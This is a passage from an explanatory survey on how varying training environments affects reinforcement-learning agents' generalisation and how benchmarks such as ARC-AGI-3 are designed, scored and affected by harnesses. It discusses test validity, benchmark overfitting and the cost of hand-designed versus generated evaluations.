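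More varied training didn't always remove the gap. In a version with continuous movement, agents trained on a single recipe lost about 95 percentage points when the recipes changed, and agents trained on 1,000 recipes still lost about 50.

### Why too much variety can slow later learning

Seth and colleagues then trained agents on ten sets of tasks in a row. Each set combined n layouts with n topologies, which gives 256 combinations when n is 16 and 65,536 when n is 256.

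With 16 of each, the agents kept improving, and their success rate at the end of a set rose from 69% on the first to 94% on the tenth. With 256 of each, they lost very little at each change of tasks but barely improved after the third set, going from 79% there to 81% on the tenth. Every increase beyond 16 lowered the final result.

Part of this difference probably comes from the amount of practice. If training on each set lasts equally long, an agent with 65,536 combinations gets 1/256 as much practice on each one as an agent with 256. The smaller sets are also easier to memorise, so the 94% doesn't prove that agents trained on them had better general skill.

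Limited practice can't be the whole explanation, though. After the full sequence, the agents in the most varied condition solved 93% of the first set, up from 77% when they had just finished training on it. They solved only 81% of the tenth set, which they had practised most recently. If they had only a general skill, and the sets were equally hard, the two scores should have been about the same. Seth and colleagues suggest that what an agent learns early on biases what it learns later, but they haven't tested this.

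The plateau persisted with larger networks, a transformer, and three methods designed to help agents keep learning. It also appeared in Kinetix, a collection of generated physics puzzles. For an agent that stops learning before deployment, as most language models do, the smaller drop at each change of tasks may matter more than the plateau.

### Choosing 30 environments out of 200

Adding environments can also make a trained agent worse at new ones. In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected 200 environments in which a model has to act on what it sees in images. They report that performance fluctuated, and sometimes fell, as they trained on more of these environments with the same total computing budget.

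They suspected that the environments interfered with one another, and tested this with a clever comparison. They made two versions of the same set, one with images and one with text descriptions of what the images showed. For each version, they trained a separate model on every environment and one model on all of them together:

| Version | Separate models | One model for all | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
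| Text | 70.4 | 69.5 | −1.3% |
| Images | 48.4 | 43.2 | −10.7% |

Both versions had the same rules and goals, so the greater loss with images can't come from conflicting rules. It must be related to how the model learns to read the images.

Zhu and colleagues then looked for a smaller set that would work better. They recorded 40 attempts at each environment, half by a small model and half by a stronger one. GPT-5 broke these attempts down into abilities, such as identifying the position of a target, and merged those that meant the same thing, which left 72 core abilities.

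Their program builds up the training set one environment at a time, and each time picks the one with the highest score:

score = λ₁ × new abilities − λ₂ × redundancy − λ₃ × conflict

The weights λ set the importance of each term. Redundancy measures how similar an environment's abilities are to those of the closest match already in the set. Conflict measures whether training on two environments would push the network's parameters in opposite directions. The program needed 30 environments to cover all 72 abilities.

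These are the results on environments outside the training set. The first number in each cell is the success rate on tasks that take a single turn, and the second is a normalised score on tasks that take several turns:

| Training set | 4-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 13.8 / 9.5 | 16.3 / 11.2 |
| All environments | 17.6 / 8.3 | 19.6 / 12.5 |
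| 30 chosen at random across categories | 17.9 / 7.1 | 20.8 / 9.5 |
| 30 chosen by the program | 21.0 / 12.2 | 23.2 / 17.0 |

The chosen 30 did best in every column, although the program had used only the smaller model to measure conflicts. Zhu and colleagues report an average relative gain of 95.6%, compared with 43.4% for training on all environments. Those averages include scores on the training environments, which differ between methods, so the scores in the table are a fairer comparison. The published results have no error bars.

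Covering abilities also explains less of the method's success than its name, Ability-aware Environment Selection, suggests. When Zhu and colleagues left out the conflict term, the program chose 34 environments, and the smaller model scored 18.5 and 6.8, which on longer tasks is worse than with no extra training. The program adds environments until they cover every core ability, so this result shows that a set can cover them all and still train a model badly.

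This result also makes it unlikely that the full set did poorly only because the model had less practice on each environment, since it would have had only slightly less practice on each with 34 environments than with 30. However, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their budget may have been too small to train the model fully on every environment.

The benefits were mostly limited to tasks similar to the training tasks. On three general tests of image understanding, the chosen 30 improved the two models' scores by an average of 1.2% and 0.2% in relative terms.

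### Spreading a fixed number of coding problems

Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied the kind of question instead of the surroundings. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, they compare 20,000 generated problems of one kind with 5,000 problems of each of four kinds. The kinds are easiest to explain with a function that doubles a number and adds 3:

- In induction, the model gets a description and some examples, such as 1 → 5 and 2 → 7, and has to write the function.
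- In abduction, it gets the function and the output 11, and has to find an input that produces it, which is 4.
- In deduction, it gets the function and the input 5, and has to work out the output, which is 13.
- In fuzzing, it gets the function and a test, such as one that requires the output to be below 100, and has to find a valid input that fails the test. The number 49 would do.

A model trained on all four kinds did significantly better on two maths tests than one trained only on induction. On new programming problems, it was slightly less likely to succeed in a single attempt, but more likely to succeed at least once in ten attempts.

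These two results are compatible. A model that solves half of all problems every time, and the rest never, scores 50% with either one attempt or ten. A model with a 40% chance on every problem scores 40% with one attempt and over 99% with ten. Training on four kinds of problem seems to have given the model some chance of solving a wider range of problems, but made it slightly less reliable.

Adding more problems of the same kind had little effect. When Sancaktar and colleagues increased the number of real programming problems from 25,000 to 81,000, performance levelled off early with either number.

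However, the four-way split not only increased the number of kinds of problem but also introduced some that may be closer to maths. Working out a function's output step by step resembles doing a calculation, so 20,000 deduction problems alone might have helped with maths as much as the mixture did. Without that comparison, the experiment can't separate the effect of variety from the effect of one of the new kinds.

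Sancaktar and colleagues found a similar pattern with a second model, Llama 3.1 8B. For that model, though, they compared the mixture with 25,000 real programming problems instead of 20,000 induction problems, so the second result isn't a repeat of the first.

### Why more environments help in some experiments and not in others

He and colleagues found steady gains and Zhu and colleagues did not, although both kept the amount of training constant. The difference between text and images may explain much of this apparent contradiction. He and colleagues' agents mostly read and write text, and Zhu and colleagues found that mixing environments did little harm when they replaced the images with text.

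*Agent-World* (2026), which trains agents to use software tools, also reports steady gains as training environments were added. Its average score on four tests rose from 18.4% with none to 38.5% with 1,978. It rose sharply from 10 to 100 environments and again from 100 to 500, then more slowly.

Smaller gains from adding environments don't necessarily mean that the new environments repeat earlier ones. *EnvFactory* (2026) found that performance improved more between 50 and 75 environments than between 75 and 85, and suggests that the later environments may overlap with earlier ones. But the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10, so the second gain would probably have been smaller even if every environment had been equally new.

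Surface variation can also carry over to new environments. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found that adding small amounts of irrelevant material to what an agent observes consistently made it more robust in other domains, plausibly because the agent has to learn to ignore details that no longer mean anything. He and colleagues would class both a new coin position and a new background in CoinRun as content, although the coin's position changes what the agent learns to pursue and the background may not.

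So the number of environments matters less than whether new ones add something the existing ones lack, such as a new order of steps, a new kind of question or an exception to a pattern the agent has relied on. The experiments don't yet provide a way to tell in advance whether an environment will do this. Zhu and colleagues had to measure conflicts inside the model, and He and colleagues can tell that a repository is new but not what a model learns from it.

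Researchers have tested some possible sources of variety much less. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that most work varies the tasks or environments but not the harness, the software that connects the model to them. Jeong and Yoon spread their 3,200 training tasks over 2,313 environments, about 1.4 tasks per environment, but showing that this helped would require a comparison with the same number of tasks from far fewer environments.

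### Useful for training, useful for testing

All these experiments measure how much a kind of variation teaches an agent. That does not always tell a tester whether an agent without the intended skill could still pass, which is what the tester needs to know.

Variation that contributes little to training can still be essential in a test. Fresh seeds had the lowest exponent in He and colleagues' experiments, but testing on them exposes an agent that has memorised its training levels. Similarly, most recordings of successful clicks failed when replayed under the surface variation in DigiWorld's phone apps.

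Adding a kind of variation to training can raise a test score a lot without making the test better evidence of the ability it is meant to measure. Suppose a robot trains only on key-and-door boards where nothing blocks the door, then takes a test in which a ball blocks the door on a third of the boards. It scores about 67%. Adding boards with a ball to its training could raise the score to 100%. That gain would make the ball seem like a very valuable kind of variation, even though the robot may only have learned a longer fixed routine. The perfect score would be no better evidence that the robot can plan than the 67% was.

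If the two training sets are otherwise alike, the improvement shows that the test contains problems that the first robot couldn't solve and the second could. Similarly, the gain from training on eight repositories instead of one shows that the software test requires something that practice on a single repository doesn't provide. The gain alone doesn't show what that is. The models might have become better at finding bugs, or used to a wider range of file layouts and error messages.

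Every estimate of a variation's value also depends on the test used to measure it. He et al. acknowledge that their loss reflects the coverage and difficulty of the held-out tasks. If a test rewards an agent for doing nothing, as τ-bench's airline tasks did, then training that makes agents more hesitant will seem to carry over well, and an exponent measured on that test would describe hesitancy. Researchers therefore can't use the size of a training gain to show that a test is valid, because they need a valid test to interpret the gain.

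## Do hand-designed games and changed rules make a better test?

Some researchers think held-out levels aren't a convincing test if one fixed program produces them all. François Chollet wants people to invent the problems and keep them secret. Zhang and colleagues want the environment's rules to change as well as its levels. Either approach could reveal that the robot fetches the key whether or not it needs it, but both have weaknesses.

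### Buying a score with practice

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, imagines a program that stores situations together with the right action for each. When it meets a new situation, it copies the action stored for the most similar one. This program hardly generalises. But if a generator supplies unlimited levels, the store can grow until almost every new situation has a close match, and the program will then play well. Chollet concludes that unlimited practice lets developers achieve a high score without improving the system's ability to generalise.

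He applies this to CoinRun by name. Its test levels are new samples of a familiar kind, and because its generator is public, developers can produce as much practice material as they like. He calls success on such a test local generalisation. He would rather measure "developer-aware" generalisation, where the problem is new to both the system and its developers. Otherwise the developers may have solved the problem themselves and built the answer into the system.

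The argument about storage has a practical limit. A situation with 20 features, each with ten possible values, has 10²⁰ versions, which is far too many to store. An agent that does well across such a wide range must have learned to ignore some of the differences, which is more than looking up answers. But it may also learn to ignore something important, as the CoinRun agents did with the coin.

Chollet makes the stronger claim that if all of a test's tasks come from one fixed program, working out how the program operates would be enough to solve every task, and that the program is presumably simple because somebody had to write it. This is right for puzzles where the test-taker has to guess a hidden rule, because if the generator picks from 50 rules, a solver that knows all 50 can try each one against the examples. It isn't true of every kind of problem. A few lines of code can multiply two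 enormous prime numbers, but knowing the code doesn't help anyone recover the primes from their product. Later in the same work, Chollet makes a weaker claim that is hard to dispute, which is that a fixed program limits how varied and complex the tasks can be and offers a possible way to cheat.

He also suggests turning existing games into better tests. An agent would train on one game, then learn several related games that the agent's developers had never seen. The simplest program that plays the original perfectly must not be the best one for the related games. This requirement is close to what structural variation means here. An agent trained on the battle game Dota 2, for instance, might have to learn League of Legends, and its score would depend on how much practice it needed.

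### How the first hand-made puzzles wore out

Chollet's own test, now called ARC-AGI-1, has 1,000 puzzles, most of them made by hand. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Chollet kept 200 puzzles private.

The ARC puzzles stayed hard for several years. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, puts performance below 20% until 2024. In that year's competition, a method that keeps training the model during the test reached 53.5%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Chollet co-founded the foundation, which now runs the tests.

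The foundation believes that leading models have since overfitted to ARC-AGI-1 and its successor, ARC-AGI-2, whether or not their developers intended it. A developer can ask a model to invent similar puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then train the model on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this can produce millions of puzzles, enough to cover most of what a private set might contain.

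As evidence, the foundation quotes Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning on one puzzle. The model's reasoning used 3 for green and 6 for magenta, which is ARC's own colour code, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the name of the test. The model's training data therefore almost certainly included ARC data. The quotation doesn't show how much of the model's score depended on that.

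Chollet wanted a test that nobody could practise for, and he chose tasks that he thought would be hard to generate artificially. He made the puzzles by hand, so he had no generator to release, but other people built one after seeing the format.

### Inside the game studio

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces puzzles with small games. The foundation set up its own studio to make them and credits fewer than 20 developers with the work. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts. There are no instructions, so the player has to find out what the actions do and what counts as winning.

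The designers could rely only on what people know without special schooling, such as that objects persist, things bounce and some objects pursue goals. They couldn't use words, numbers, recognisable pictures or conventions like green meaning "go". The grid with the key, the door and the green goal would have broken several of these rules.

Every game needs more than one mechanic. The first level is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers consider it a mistake to build a game that only makes one mechanic bigger or harder.

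The designers also had a check on novelty. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than the two separate solution programs combined. For example, if each game needed a 100-line program, they would be too similar if a single program of 100 lines or fewer could solve both. This check is more demanding than counting levels, but its threshold is lenient. Two 100-line programs that share 90 lines could merge into one of 110 lines, and the games would still count as distinct.

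Automatic players then tested whether levels could be solved without skill. All but the introductory levels had to remain unsolved after a million steps of random play, and in general the studio allowed a random player to solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts. The foundation accepts that random play sometimes solves an introductory level. In the game ls20, it solves the first level once in 355 attempts.

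Finally, members of the public tried the games at a testing centre in San Francisco. Ten people attempted each game, and the studio kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people finished each game, not that a typical person can finish them all.

### What the foundation keeps private

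The final collection has 135 games:

- 25 are public and serve mainly to demonstrate the format.
- 55 are semi-private. The foundation uses them to test models over the internet, which carries a small risk that a company could retain them.
- 55 are fully private, for a competition with prize money, and only a few partners have access to them.

The private games are harder than the public ones and share few mechanics with them. The designers made them different because the private puzzles in earlier tests resembled the public ones so closely that practising on similar puzzles helped.

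The foundation never reports scores on the public games on its official leaderboard. To show why, it released a program that gets 100% on those games by replaying human moves, as D'Oro and colleagues did with their recordings of computer tasks. ARC Prize (2026) mentions a prize-winning entrant who found that results on the public games did not reliably predict results on the competition leaderboard. That is one person's experience, but it is what one would expect if the private games differ from the public ones.

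### How the score works

ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently a player learns. If a typical successful person finishes a level in h actions and the agent takes a actions, the agent's score for the level is

S = min(1.15, h ÷ a)²

An agent that needs ten times as many actions as the person to complete a level would score 1% on it. The foundation stops an agent that has used five times the human number, which lowers its score only slightly because it could have earned at most 4% on that level. Later levels count for more than earlier ones, and an agent's score for a game cannot exceed the weighted share of levels it completed.

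Because of the squaring, an agent that finishes every level of every game but takes twice as many actions as people do would get only 25%. A score of 30% could mean that an agent finished everything somewhat inefficiently, or that it played under a third of the games perfectly and failed at the rest.

The formula also discourages blind search. The winning entry in a 2025 trial competition with three private games scored 12.58%. It used a small network that learned which actions would change the screen and explored as many of them as it could.

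### Six months from 0.5% to 99.9%

At release, the best of the leading models was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.50% on the semi-private games. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July 2026. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness that connected it to the games.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes both versions. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and it carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses features that the model's developer designed. It preserves the model's internal reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long histories. These are the scores at each setting for how much the model reasons:

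| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline figures come from different settings. At high effort, the gap is 45 points. The adapter's best run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

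TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra did better in the adapter with no reasoning than in the Standard harness with maximum reasoning. TNW also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol got in the Standard harness, a comparison TNW itself had published.

But the article's title overstates the case, because the adapter contains no advice about the games and preserves the model's own reasoning. Other harnesses do supply knowledge. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists one built with as much human knowledge as possible, which scored 95.3% on the public games. Much of the credit for that score belongs to the people who wrote the harness.

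The gap shows that the Standard score measures at least two abilities, working out an unfamiliar game and writing notes good enough to continue from. People in the human trials had no notepad, but they kept their train of thought between moves, so the adapter is closer to their situation in this respect. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness by arguing that it treats all companies alike and that a truly general system should be able to manage with it. Both are reasonable arguments for keeping the score, but a low score still doesn't prove that a model can't work out the rules.

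This affects the early scores too. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the leaderboard had got past the first level. With retained reasoning and compressed histories, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels. The foundation had seen a similar jump before release. Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game after researchers at Duke University gave it a harness they had developed on three others. On another public game, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. So the 0.50% score in March reflected both missing ability and missing support, and the rise since then doesn't measure progress in either alone.

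Strands Agents, whose developers make software for running agents, later reported 99.95% for Opus 5 with its own harness. This claim deserves more caution because it is the vendor's own figure, and it would be comparable with the official 30.16% only if it came from the same private games.

### What Astra's result rules out

Replaying a recording, playing at random or searching blindly could not have produced Astra's score. A replayed recording fails on private games, random play almost never gets past the introductory levels, and blind search uses too many actions. In the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels. ARC-AGI-3 is better at excluding policies that lack the skill than any test of held-out levels from a single generator.

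A model that has practised on thousands of generated lookalikes is harder to exclude. The foundation calls this domain-specific overfitting and tries to leave such systems off its official leaderboard, but it can't tell from a score what a company trained on. The private games have different mechanics from the public ones, but the screen, the controls and the way levels build on one another are the same. A model could learn from lookalikes that the first level demonstrates the controls and that later levels combine earlier ideas. Whether that is overfitting or a sensible thing to learn about games depends, as it did with CoinRun, on what the tester wants to claim.

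ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation, but says the games have fixed mechanics and definite goals and don't represent the complexity of the real world.

### More attempts, more tasks or more rules

Zhang and colleagues start from a different complaint. Developers say that they are "scaling environments" when they may be doing any of three things, which Zhang and colleagues separate by what the developer adds. Let E be an environment, meaning a rule set, x a task within it, and τ a trajectory, the record of one attempt:

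- Adding trajectories gives the agent more or better records of attempts at the same tasks. This widens p(τ | E, x).
- Adding tasks gives it new goals, constraints or starting positions under the same rules. This widens p(x | E).
- Adding environments gives it new actions, dynamics, observations or feedback. This widens p(E).

Recording another thousand runs on the key-and-door grid adds trajectories, and moving the green square adds a task. Making the door relock after ten steps adds an environment, because a robot that goes back for something may now need the key twice.

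Some projects produce all three, so Zhang and colleagues look first at the main product and then at whether the rules changed. If a system generates websites but checks only that the buttons needed for certain tasks work, they count it as adding tasks. They count the output as a new environment only if it has its own rules and an agent can explore it repeatedly.

They also propose a way to measure what a test on one rule set misses. Let V(E) be an agent's average return in environment E after a fixed number of steps in which to adapt, and let E₀ be the environment where its developers tested it. The mismatch is the average of

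|V(E) − V(E₀)|

over the range of environments. Suppose the agent gets 0.8 in E₀, 1.0 in a second environment and 0.6 in a third. Its average over the other two is also 0.8, which makes the original test look accurate. The mismatch is 0.2, because the test was wrong by that much each time.

### Three objections to changing the rules

Zhang and colleagues wrote a position paper, so the case for their proposal rests on argument more than on experiments. They answer three objections.

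Some people think the quality of tests matters more than their number, since people carefully designed many of the most successful ones. Zhang and colleagues agree that expert design is often the quickest way to a good test. They think generated rules are useful when a tester needs many controlled changes with little effort.

Others say that most agents will work under one set of rules, so adding tasks is enough. Zhang and colleagues largely accept this. They restrict their claim to agents that have to adapt when the rules change, so it is only about what some tests should measure.

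The objection most relevant to testing is that agents will overfit to the quirks of artificial environments and then fail on real websites and machines. Zhang and colleagues reply that real platforms rarely let anyone change one rule at a time, and that learned simulations can make artificial worlds richer. Both points are fair, but only a test on real platforms could show that an agent's success under generated rules carries over to real ones.

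### Regularities one level up

Two projects from 2025 try to generate rules. Verma, Huang and colleagues built gg-bench, which tests models on generated games, and AutoEnv generates environments that differ both in their rules and in how they measure success. Zhang and colleagues class both as programmatic generators, which are programs that take a set of parameters and return a working environment. A tester can recreate an environment exactly, change a single rule and check with ordinary code that the result behaves as intended. Zhang and colleagues see learned simulators as the main alternative. These can produce a wider range of worlds, but they are harder to control, and it is harder to check that they score an agent correctly.

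Rule sets written by a program still share a pattern. Suppose a program generates rule sets for the key-and-door grid by choosing which of eight objects opens the door and which of four actions the agent must use with it. The tester trains an agent on 24 of the 32 possible rule sets and holds back eight. A routine that tries every object with every action will open the door under all eight unseen rule sets, because the door always needs one object and one action. The earlier routine relied in the same way on the goal staying in its corner.

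Scoring agents on efficiency helps if the environment contains a clue. Suppose the door shows a picture of the object that opens it. A player who understands the picture needs 2.5 tries on average to find the right action, while the routine needs 16.5. If each try counts as one action, ARC-AGI-3's formula would give the routine about 2%. But once an agent has trained on enough of these doors, "use the object in the picture" becomes another routine. AdA's training in XLand had a similar limit, since all the hidden rules had the same form, a condition and a result.

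Chollet saw this difficulty in 2019. He proposed a generator that keeps learning and looks for tasks that are new and challenging for the system it is testing. He said it should draw on an outside source of complexity, such as the real world, because otherwise it would eventually stop producing anything new.

### The price of each approach

Human designers have habits too, and 135 games made by a small studio with one engine and one list of design rules will share more of those habits than the number of games might suggest. The habits are harder to identify than a generator's choices, which a programmer can list in full from the code, because nobody can list the ideas that a group of designers didn't have. This makes the habits harder to exploit deliberately, but also harder for the tester to find and break.

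Hand-designed test sets also tend to be small, which makes their scores less precise. If an agent gets either full marks or zero on each game, a score of 62.7% on 55 games has a margin of error of about 13 points as an estimate for other games from the same studio. Even an agent that solved all 55 might fail on up to 5% of such games. A generator could easily reduce this uncertainty by producing more games, but only for the kind of game it generates.

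Hand-made games are slow to produce and check. The foundation recorded 486 people trying 414 candidate games. If each person attended one session at the minimum fee of $115, their fees would total about $56,000, not including the designers' pay. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* had predicted more than 150 games at launch.

Hand-designed tests can also become too easy quickly. ARC-AGI-1 remained difficult for about five years, but scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.50% to near the maximum, with the more generous harness, in six months. If models really have learned to work out unfamiliar games, the test hasn't failed, but the same 55 games can no longer separate the best models under that harness. The foundation is already considering replacements.

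ARC-AGI-3 combines the two approaches, because each of its games has a different set of rules that people designed by hand. Its results therefore can't show whether hand design or changing the rules makes the test better. To find out, someone would have to test the same models on generated rule sets that people find equally difficult and that are also kept private. If models did much better on the generated games, that would suggest that they were exploiting patterns that human designers avoid.
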